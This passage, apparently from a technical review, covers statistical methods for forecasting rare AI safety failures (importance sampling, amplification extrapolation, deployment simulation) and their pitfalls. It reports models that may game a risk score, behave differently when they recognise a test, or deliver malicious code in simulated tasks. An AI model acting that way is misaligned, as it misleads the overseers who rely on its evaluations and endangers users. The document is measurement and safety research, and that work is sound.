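where j runs over the highest scores in the large group, those beyond the range of the small one. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce L.

A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, for example, raising the scores in the small group raises the line. In a run without protection against this, the squared error on new queries fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of the training signal that would raise a query's score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

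The two main experiments were small. In the first, Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, had to keep a password secret. The forecasts extrapolated from 44 prompts to 891, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks that the smaller sample usually missed. Training on 33 passwords reduced the squared error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60, making the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

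In the second experiment, a small neural network moved an agent across a grid to a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The forecasts extrapolated from 96 layouts to 1,920. Their squared error fell by a factor of 14, close to the factor of 15 from training the agent directly on the task. After a simple correction fitted to the forecasts from the training layouts, the error fell by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for direct training.

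In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When leaks are that unlikely, a developer has little use for an accurate forecast. A gentler version of the training, which kept the model close to its original behaviour, is more relevant to a model that still fails sometimes. It reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the WildChat prompts.

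This training could also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game depends only on the first word fragment of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in models with four billion parameters. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did. They have not tried the method on any model with more than eight billion parameters.

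### Extrapolating over queries and over time

A gamma process and Jones and colleagues' line both extrapolate a fitted tail beyond the tester's data. Developers who expect longer sessions need the gamma process, which predicts how far a safety behaviour will have weakened by a later turn. If they expect more users, they need the line, which predicts how dangerous the worst query will be in a larger collection, regardless of the order in which the queries arrive.

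As with the gamma process, the tester can check the line on held-out data. A tester with 10,000 scored queries can fit the line to 1,000 of them and predict the highest score among the rest. This check would reveal a bend in the tail within that range, but not a kind of query too rare to appear among the 10,000.

A tester could also combine the two directions by scoring whole sessions. The elicitation probability would be the chance that a 50-turn session with a given opening contains at least one failure, so the score would already include any wear during the session. The tester would use the line to extrapolate from a few hundred openings to the much larger number that users will type. Jones and colleagues tested only single replies and multiple-choice answers, so the tester would first have to check that the highest scores for whole sessions also lie on a line.

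## Amplifying rare failures and correcting for the amplification

To forecast the most dangerous of many queries, a tester needs the elicitation probability of each test query, which is often too small to measure by ordinary sampling. A red-team test makes failures more common, but the tester doesn't know by how much. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can instead alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often on the same query, then calculate how much the alteration amplified the probability of each failure.

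### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives the reply y to a fixed query, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(y)h(y) over all possible replies. The altered copy, which statisticians call the proposal, gives the same reply with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing, so

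P = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from the proposal, where each failure counts as its weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y), and every other reply counts as zero. To estimate this average by importance sampling, the tester draws N replies from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can.

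Both models write one word or word fragment (a token) at a time, so the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose a failure needs two steps, a compliant opening and then the dangerous answer. The original model takes the first with probability 0.001 and the second with probability 0.1, so it fails once in 10,000 replies. For the proposal, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, so it fails 10% of the time. Each failure has the weight

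(0.001/0.2) × (0.1/0.5) = 0.001.

A thousand replies from the proposal will contain about 100 failures, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error just under 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.1 million replies to be as precise.

The weight is the reciprocal of an acceleration factor, which is 1,000 here. Engineers have to estimate that factor with a link function, but with importance sampling the tester can calculate it exactly for every reply. This requires access to the full probabilities of both models, so in practice only developers and people testing open-weight models can use the method.

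Importance sampling doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Most safe replies have a weight of about 1, so in the example a single false alarm would add about 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true rate. But a judge that wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 1,000 will flag only about 100 of the proposal's replies, few enough for people to read.

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies the same calculation to a model that receives random inputs. The tester draws dangerous inputs more often than they would normally occur, then weights each one by how common it would normally be relative to how common it is in the test. This would give an exact correction for a red-team test if the tester knew how likely each query was to come from the red team and from ordinary users. Nobody knows the probability for ordinary users, so in practice the method works for a model's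 replies but not for people's requests.

### A route the proposal leaves rare

Suppose the original model fails 1 time in 10,000, by one of two routes. Route A, perhaps a plain answer, has probability 1 in 100,000. Route B, perhaps the same answer inside a short story, has probability 9 in 100,000. The proposal raises route A's probability to 10% and leaves route B's unchanged.

In a run of 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing no failure by route B is

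(1 − 0.00009)^1000 ≈ 0.91.

In these runs, the tester sees about 100 failures by route A, each with a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, with an apparent error of just under 10%. In the other 9% of runs, route B usually appears once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Averaged over many runs, the estimates match the true rate, though almost every individual estimate is far from it.

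Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the proposal's failure probability, the squared relative error of an estimate from N replies is on average

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. It is zero if the proposal amplifies them all by the same factor. In the two-route example, the first term is about 9 and the second about 8,990. Ordinary sampling would have a total of 9,999, so the proposal saves only 10% of the replies. But a tester who has seen only route A will calculate a total of about 9 and believe that the proposal is over a thousand times better than ordinary sampling.

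Route B has an acceleration factor of 1, so the tester learns nothing about it from the many failures by route A, as with a masked failure mode in a hardware test. The tester would need about 33,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing route B at least once.

The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It falls when a few weights dominate. In the runs without route B, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum and doesn't reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot show that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed. Comparing several proposals built in different ways is a better check, because they may not all miss the same route.

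### How well altered models work

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity without retraining it. They also blend each proposal with the original model, so every reply the original could give remains possible. Blending satisfies the condition for a correct average, but it wouldn't make route B more common.

With 1,000 steered replies per request, most of Angell and colleagues' estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In a separate test on flattery and invented facts, its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary replies left out requests for which those replies contained no failure, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities below 1 in 10,000. The method also produced estimates as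 low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by counting.

To check much smaller probabilities, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true rates they could calculate another way. In most of their tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a short text. At every step of an ordinary text, the model computes the probability that this token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even from a text that never contains the token. This let them estimate reference rates as low as one in a billion with an error of about 1%. Counting how many texts contain the token would take about 100 billion texts to get the error down to even 10%.

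Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. They tested it on 319 events. For texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 texts to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was about 950 times more efficient, and for events this rare the gain stayed above 800-fold at every text length and accuracy they report.

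The savings were smaller for events that required three tokens. Including training, the largest gain was 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a set order. It was 11-fold when any order counted, because the copy then had to cover every order. For the more common events, training used more compute than it saved. For the ordered events, the compute used and saved were equal at an event probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

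These tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The events were also easy to define, and Yang and colleagues could always give the training a useful signal, such as the target token's probability. For an agent that deletes important data, they suggest a signal based on a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. The signal must favour every important way of failing, because neglecting one causes the two-route error, while favouring some attempts that turn out harmless only wastes samples.

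### Why long outputs are harder

A small mismatch at each token becomes a large one over a long reply, because the weight multiplies all the ratios together. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio at each token varies independently among failing replies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical token is then only about 10% more or less likely under one model than the other. After L tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.01 × L, and if it is roughly normally distributed, the effective sample size is a fraction

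e^(−0.01L)

of the number of failures. A thousand failing replies of 100 tokens are worth about 370 equally weighted ones. At 500 tokens they are worth about 7, and at 1,000 tokens they are worth less than one. The estimate then depends on a few enormous weights that most runs never see, so it will usually be too low.

One of Angell and colleagues' remedies is to let the altered model write only the start of a reply and have the original model finish it. The original's tokens have a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight stops changing at the switch. This suits failures that depend on how a reply opens, as with many refusals, but not an agent that may fail at its 300th step. Yang and colleagues' method worked well in tests on texts of up to 50 tokens, but an agent's session can run to many thousands.

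### Extrapolating along an amplification scale

A tester can avoid weighting the samples by measuring the failure rate at several known degrees of amplification and extrapolating back to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, sample from blends of the tested model and a less safe variant. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly with the blend proportions, as long as the rate is below 50%. Their method, logit-path extrapolation, extends this line to the unblended model to forecast its failure rate.

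They tried it on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. The score measures only whether a method ranks the requests correctly, so estimating every rate ten times too low would not have changed it.

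Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the rates themselves. Their scale comes from safety training. Level −1 is the model after that training, level 0 is an earlier version, and higher levels continue from −1 through 0 in the same direction. At each step of a reply, the log-odds between any two possible next tokens change linearly with the level. If α is the level and the tester measures the failure rate at level α*, the forecast is

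ln P(α) = ln P(α*) + s(α − α*),

where s is the slope. This is an accelerated test with a log-linear link, and the amplification level is the stress. The acceleration factor between α* and the safety-trained model is e^(s(α* + 1)).

A hardware tester would need a second stress level to estimate the slope. ALE gets it from the same batch of replies. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, P(α) = Σ p_α(y), and differentiating its logarithm gives

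d ln P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d ln p_α(y)/dα.

The fraction in brackets is each reply's share of all failures at that level. The slope is therefore the average rate, over the failures, at which a reply's log-probability changes with the level. The tester can calculate it from the token probabilities that the software computed while writing the replies.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that checks a secret token. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At level 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies failed, or about 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the forecast for the safety-trained model, 5.5 levels lower, would be

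0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.00003,

an acceleration factor of about 3,800. The long extrapolation makes the forecast sensitive. With a slope of 1.7, it would be three times lower.

In the earlier invented test at stress levels 4 and 8, the data couldn't show whether the log-linear link was right. Reichherzer and colleagues could check their link by counting failures directly at levels −1 and 0, using about 200,000 replies in one case. Of 41 forecasts, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The rates were as low as a few in 100,000, and each forecast used only 1,024 judged replies, plus a larger number that didn't need judging. In a related comparison, direct sampling with 1,024 ordinary replies per target found no failures for 30 of 49 targets. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code.

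### Where the line bends

The failure rate can't rise above 100%, so the line flattens as failures become common. A tester who measures there finds too shallow a slope and forecasts too high a rate. In one task, 698 of 1,024 amplified replies failed, and the forecasts would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no forecast if more than half of the replies fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after drawing the replies for that task's direct count.

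ALE chooses a level by measuring how far the amplified model's replies diverge from those of the level 0 version, without needing to judge the replies. Measuring just one level above the chosen one made the forecasts much worse. In one experiment, 6 of 35 forecasts from that higher level were accurate to within a factor of three, compared with 29 of the 31 available forecasts from two levels below the chosen one.

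The line can also bend near ordinary conditions, where the tester has no data. In the two-route example, suppose that each level of amplification multiplies route A's failure rate by ten and leaves route B's at 9 in 100,000. Route A's rate rises from 1 in 100,000 at level 0 to 1% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. The total rates at levels 3 and 4 are 1.009% and 10.009%, so the line through them looks like that of a single route and leads back to about 1 in 100,000 at level 0, where the true total is 10 in 100,000. The bend becomes obvious only at level 1, where route A accounts for 10 of the 19 failures per 100,000.

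A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes such a case. The tested model calls its user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million, but the less safe variant uses "numbskull" more often. The extrapolation then predicts one insult in a million replies, when the actual rate is eleven in a million.

Reichherzer and colleagues found real failures that amplification didn't produce. They compared the failing programs from direct sampling with those from the amplified model, and also reweighted each amplified batch by importance sampling. In one encryption task, none of the 21 failures counted by direct sampling matched a failure from the amplified model. Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the extrapolated line gave one 31% too high. The line was also based on almost no information about the programs missing from the amplified samples, so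 its accuracy may be partly luck.

In a task that involved reading uploaded files, only one of eight directly counted failures matched, and the line was eight times too low. Those eight programs weren't dangerous, because they read the file safely, but they didn't handle an error that the benchmark tests for. After safety training, the insecure form never appeared in 100,000 replies, leaving only this milder failure, which amplification rarely produced.

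Where nearly all the failing programs did match, importance sampling was usually more accurate than the line. But it became unreliable when Reichherzer and colleagues sampled too far up the scale. At three levels above the chosen one, it underestimated one rate by a factor of 283. A single reply that had supplied 99% of the estimate one level lower didn't occur there. So a large disagreement between the line and the reweighted estimate is a useful warning, although both can miss the same route.

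### Sampling only from the original model

In Weighted Ensemble sampling, a method from molecular simulation, the unaltered model writes many replies in parallel, and the software pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies replies that seem likely to fail, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to keep each group's total the same. Suppose ten unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.1 and only one seems likely to fail. The software could replace that one with five copies of weight 0.02, and keep five of the other nine with a weight of 0.18 each. Every continuation comes from the original model, so the estimated failure rate is correct on average however the software forms the groups.

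The gain from weighted ensemble sampling is modest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model with 33 million parameters would write a toxic story from a harmless opening. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000. With the best grouping listed for that opening, the average over 40 runs was 1.29 in 100,000, but single runs typically missed by about 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about twice as many replies to be as accurate. Grouping by the toxicity of the text so far was worse than ordinary sampling, perhaps because an early fragment reveals little about how a story will end.

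The method's main advantage is that it takes fewer samples away from an overlooked route to failure. In the example with ten replies, a route among the nine unpromising ones keeps five ninths of its samples. The tester can also reuse the replies after widening the failure criterion. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the reference rate rose to 29 in 100,000. Their method estimated a rate close to that from the old samples, but importance sampling with a steered model estimated 12 in 100,000 because its proposal had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure.

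### When underestimates cost more

An estimate ten times too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, while one ten times too high may only delay a release. Ordinary squared error penalises the overestimate 100 times more. Scores based on the logarithm of the estimate avoid this, but they are infinite when an estimator finds no failures and returns zero.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is. If P is the true rate and E the estimate, the score is

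∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^a dt, from t = P to t = E,

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If ε is negligible, a = 1.5 penalises a tenfold error equally in both directions. With a = 2, a tenfold underestimate costs about 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate about 1.4.

The choice of how to weigh overestimates against underestimates changed which estimator did best. In tests on models with one to four layers, the paper's own estimator often did best when both kinds of error were weighted equally. An older one that tends to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. These tests measured how well each estimator predicted how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's top-ranked output, which is very different from forecasting unsafe replies. But in any such comparison, a developer should decide how serious each kind of error would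 be before choosing an estimator.

### What a fixed prompt leaves out

All these methods except Parulekar and Liu's estimate a failure rate for given prompts, while a long-run rate averages over everything users type. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. If only one user in 1,000 chose that rewording, the average rate would be about 200 times the rate for the original.

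The tester can draw many prompts from ordinary use, estimate each one's failure probability by importance sampling, and then average the estimates or extrapolate to the highest failure probability in a larger set of prompts. When Angell and colleagues did this with the reworded requests, estimates for 30% of them predicted the highest failure probability among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so most of the original requests had reworded versions in both parts, and predicting entirely new requests would be harder.

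A single prompt also has no conversation history. Angell and colleagues suggest covering a whole conversation by multiplying the weights over all its turns, with a simulated user writing the user's messages. They haven't tested this, and the weights would be even less stable than for one long reply.

Amplifying one reply at a time would be more practical. The tester could pause an ordinary session and copy its context, as before, but use importance sampling to estimate the probability that the next reply fails. Fifty ordinary replies per pause are too few to measure a probability of 1 in 10,000, but in the example at the start of this section, 1,000 replies from an altered model measured it to within 10%. Fifty sessions with 20 pauses each would then need a million replies, compared with about 1.1 billion for ordinary sampling.

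The tester could use these measurements to check whether a safety behaviour weakens during ordinary use and, if it does, fit a gamma process. This would require neither a hostile user nor a guessed link. Nobody appears to have tried it. An altered model that covers the likely routes to failure early in a session may miss routes that appear later, so the tester would have to recheck its coverage at each pause.

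## Checking the forecast against deployed models

After release, a developer can count failures in real use and compare the count with the forecast. A developer who releases a new model every few months can use the error in one forecast to correct the next.

### What engineers learn from field data

In *Using accelerated tests to predict service life in highly variable environments*, Meeker, Escobar and Chan (2002) write that carmakers would like a three-month test that predicts how well a coating will last for 5 or 10 years. They warn that inadequate models will make such predictions seriously wrong.

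A reasonable link function can give a wrong forecast, as a laboratory test of resin-coated insulation shows. Testers heated 78 pieces until they failed, 26 at each of three temperatures. The median lifetimes were 114 days at 245°C, 218 days at 220°C and 560 days at 195°C. Extrapolating from the two hotter medians with the Arrhenius link gives 447 days at 195°C, a fifth too short.

A joint model fits the test results and the field failures together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint modelling accelerated life tests and field data for reliability prediction*, assume that a unit tested at stress level k survives to time t with probability

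exp(−ηₖ t^α),

where α determines whether the hazard rises or falls, and a link function relates ηₖ to the stress. In the field, the stress varies with weather, load and habits, and usually nobody records it. Xu and colleagues therefore replace t^α with a random process that has the same average. If this is a gamma process with scale 1, the probability of surviving to time t in the field is

(1 + η₀)^(−t^α) = exp(−ω t^α), with ω = ln(1 + η₀),

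where η₀ is the value at the ordinary stress level. Both formulas contain the same α because the model assumes that field conditions change the speed of ageing but not the kind of failure. Xu and colleagues then estimate the parameters from the test and field records together, counting units that still work in the field as censored.

Xu and colleagues tried this on the insulation data, treating the pieces at 195°C as field units. From the two hotter tests alone, they estimated a 78% chance of surviving 400 days, with a 95% interval from 56% to 95%. The joint model gave 96%, with an interval from 92% to 98%. All 26 pieces lasted at least 470 days, but the joint model had already used those lifetimes, so its estimate was not a forecast of new data. The pieces treated as field units were also in a laboratory at a constant temperature.

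Before the degradation model is applied to AI, the average ageing rate in the field should be allowed to exceed the rate at the laboratory's ordinary stress level, because real users may press a language model harder than the tester expected. The degradation model currently sets these two rates equal, and random variation around that average can only raise the chance of survival.

Field data on an old product can also help predict when a new one will fail. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2008), in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, relate life tests to field data such as warranty returns, then predict the failure times of a newly designed product in the same use environment. An AI developer is in a similar position when it releases a new model to its existing users.

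### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is the closest published check on such forecasts for AI. The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the replies, and the share that fail is the forecast. This method, called deployment simulation, needs neither stress nor a link function. After release, the same grader checks a sample of real traffic.

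The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones after the release, still without having seen the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

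OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and production rates on a logarithmic scale. The wide range of failure rates, from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A forecaster who knew only which kinds of failure were common would also have achieved one.

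The comparison can't reveal errors that the grader makes both before and after release, and these errors can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose that the grader wrongly flags 10 safe replies in every 100,000, and that without those false flags the forecast would be 1 failure per 100,000 and the production rate 4. With them, the forecast would be 11 and the measured production rate 14, so the production rate would appear to be about 27% above the forecast when it is really four times as high.

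The simulation also omits some of the degradation within a conversation. Some of the sampled conversations are long, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If the new model tends to weaken after making concessions, replaying a conversation in which the old model made none will not reveal that weakness. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They did not publish failure rates by conversation length, which would help show whether safety behaviour weakens in ordinary use.

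### From difficult prompts to production rates

The study also tested a forecast based on harsher conditions. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations consist of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so they act as a stress test. For each kind of failure, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

ln q = m ln x + c,

where x is a model's failure rate on the challenging prompts and q is its rate in production. They fitted m and c to the three earlier models, then used GPT-5.4's result on the challenging prompts to forecast its production rate. The line relates test to field across successive models, whereas a hardware link relates them across levels of stress.

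If m is 1, the acceleration factor x/q is the same for every model. The published rates give these factors for six kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 50 | 210 | 80 | 180 |
| Sexual content | 80 | 120 | 40 | 60 |
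| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |

The factor for graphic violence was fairly stable, but the one for hate fell almost ninefold in two releases. A developer who had measured it on GPT-5 and applied it to GPT-5.2 would have forecast about 2 hateful replies per 100,000, but the actual rate in production was 17.8. A factor can fall like this if a developer trains a model on prompts similar to the test, because the model then improves more on the test than in ordinary use. The study doesn't establish whether this happened.

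Fitting a line to only three earlier models doesn't solve the problem. For violent wrongdoing, the slope m is about −0.6, so a worse result on the challenging prompts leads to a lower forecast. The line for sexual content also slopes downwards. It gave a forecast of 54 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about half the production rate of 110.

Forecast errors are larger when the failure rate on the challenging prompts is zero. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, and the forecast from the line was 0.7 failures per 100,000 in production. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly lower than GPT-5.2's 13.2. For extremism, the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6, but all four models scored 0.0% on the challenging prompts, so those scores did not show whether the behaviour was becoming more common.

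Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method correctly predicted if a failure would become more or less common. Among the kinds of failure that both methods covered, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were the ties for extremism, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10.

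Simulation predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did in six of the nine categories. The median errors were similar, at a factor of about 1.5 for simulation and 1.9 for the challenging prompts. But simulation was not off by more than a factor of about 3.5 in any category, while the challenging prompts gave a rate for extremism that was more than thirty times too low.

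### The previous model's rate

The simplest forecast is that each failure rate will stay the same as the one measured on the previous model. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse.

Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so the previous rate was often already a good forecast. When the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation did better than the previous rate in 8 of 11 cases. For smaller changes, it did better in only 3 of 9. For example, GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 replies per 100,000. Simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the production rate was 207. Simulation also forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, but they rose to 322.

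The developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't use the 8 out of 11 result to decide when to trust the simulation. A large forecast change could be real, as with the lies about tools, or it could come from the simulation, as with the fabricated facts.

### What caused the largest errors

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but production had 35.2, about 21 times as many. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

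To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations. Any difference from the real replies' failure rate must come from the test environment or chance, because the model and the conversations are the same. They measured the effect of the change in traffic by comparing the regenerated replies' failure rate with GPT-5.4's failure rate on the older GPT-5.2 conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking.

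Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. Tools remain a problem because an agent's next step may depend on a web page or file that has changed since the original conversation. A developer also can't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems.

They therefore had another language model imitate the tools in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions looked realistic, which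 is necessary for a good forecast but doesn't guarantee one.

Traffic contributed less than the environment to the largest errors, but production rates still varied considerably. For the typical kind of failure, the rate varied more between weeks of the same deployment than between models, while the categories with the biggest swings varied more between models. OpenAI also changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during deployments, so the weekly variation doesn't come only from users. A forecast of a single long-run rate should therefore include a range that allows for this variation, even if the sampling error is tiny.

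People outside the company can't replay its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and found that the forecasts were usually within about a factor of three of production rates. But for the six kinds of failure most related to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats, so it has little in common with long agent sessions.

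### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete runs to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each one came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

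A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In the model's reasoning, explicit statements that it was being tested for alignment appeared in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming (such as deception or sabotage), 1.2% of runs designed to detect cheating on tasks, and 0.018% of production conversations. A model might recognise a test without writing this down, so the share of runs in which recognition affects its behaviour is unknown.

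Suppose a stress really makes failures K times as common, but the model recognises a share r of the test runs and its failure rate in those runs is multiplied by g. If it almost never mistakes ordinary use for a test, the acceleration factor becomes

K × (1 − r + r·g).

With K = 100 and g = 0.1, the factor is about 76 if the model recognises 27% of the runs, and 10 if it recognises all of them. A developer who divides by 100 in the second case will forecast a failure rate ten times too low. The upper bound calculated from 10,000 trials without a failure will also be ten times too low, at 0.000003 instead of 0.00003.

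The developer has to compare the stressed trials with real traffic to get the correct factor of 10. Unstressed trials in the same test environment don't reveal the error if the model recognises those as tests too, because both failure rates fall tenfold and their ratio is still 100.

Even a correction factor of 10 may be wrong for the next model. Suppose that model fails just as often in ordinary use, but recognising a test cuts its failures a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Its failure rate in tests will be ten times lower, and a developer who still corrects by a factor of 10 will report a tenfold improvement even though the failure rate in ordinary use hasn't changed.

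In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report from October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs of simulated cybersecurity tasks. Newer Claude models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, so it is unclear why the rate fell.

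Recognition can also distort the measured link between stress and failure, because harsher tests may be easier to recognise. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to stress, with 0.1% at the ordinary level of 1, 0.4% at level 4 and 0.8% at level 8. Recognising a test halves the model's failure rate, and the model recognises half the runs at level 4 and all of them at level 8. The tester then measures 0.3% and 0.4%. An inverse-power link fitted to these points gives about 0.17% at level 1, above the true rate of 0.1%. A model that believes its targets are simulated may also behave worse than in real use, which would make g greater than 1 and the forecast too high.

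Recognition probably doesn't explain the errors from the challenging prompts, because those prompts came from real conversations. It is a greater concern for scripted red-team tests and artificial agent tasks. A developer can run the same detector on its stress tests and production traffic, and report both results with the acceleration factor.

### Before and after each release

Before release, a developer should record its forecasts, the failure criterion, the grader, the scoring method and the period in which it will count failures. In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts in April 2026, and simulation beat the challenging prompts in 8 of 9 categories. They then found a mistake in the estimates from the challenging prompts, and correcting it reduced the score to 6 of 9. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which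 had favoured their own method. Because they had registered the original forecasts, they could report the effect of each correction.

The developer should include the previous model's failure rates as a competing forecast. If an elaborate stress model can't predict more accurately than those rates over several releases, it is mainly useful for finding weaknesses.

After release, the developer can divide the production rate by the forecast to get a calibration factor for the next model. This would have worked well for harassment, where the production rates were 1.8 and 1.9 times the simulated rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of these factors would have raised it from 36.5 to 68 per 100,000, close to the production rate of 63.4. For violent wrongdoing, the factors were 1.4 and 4.0, and the same correction would have raised the forecast from 15.9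 per 100,000, which was exactly right, to 43. Across the nine categories, the correction would have improved only about half of the forecasts. Developers should therefore report how much the calibration factor has varied across past releases, which is hard to estimate from only one or two.

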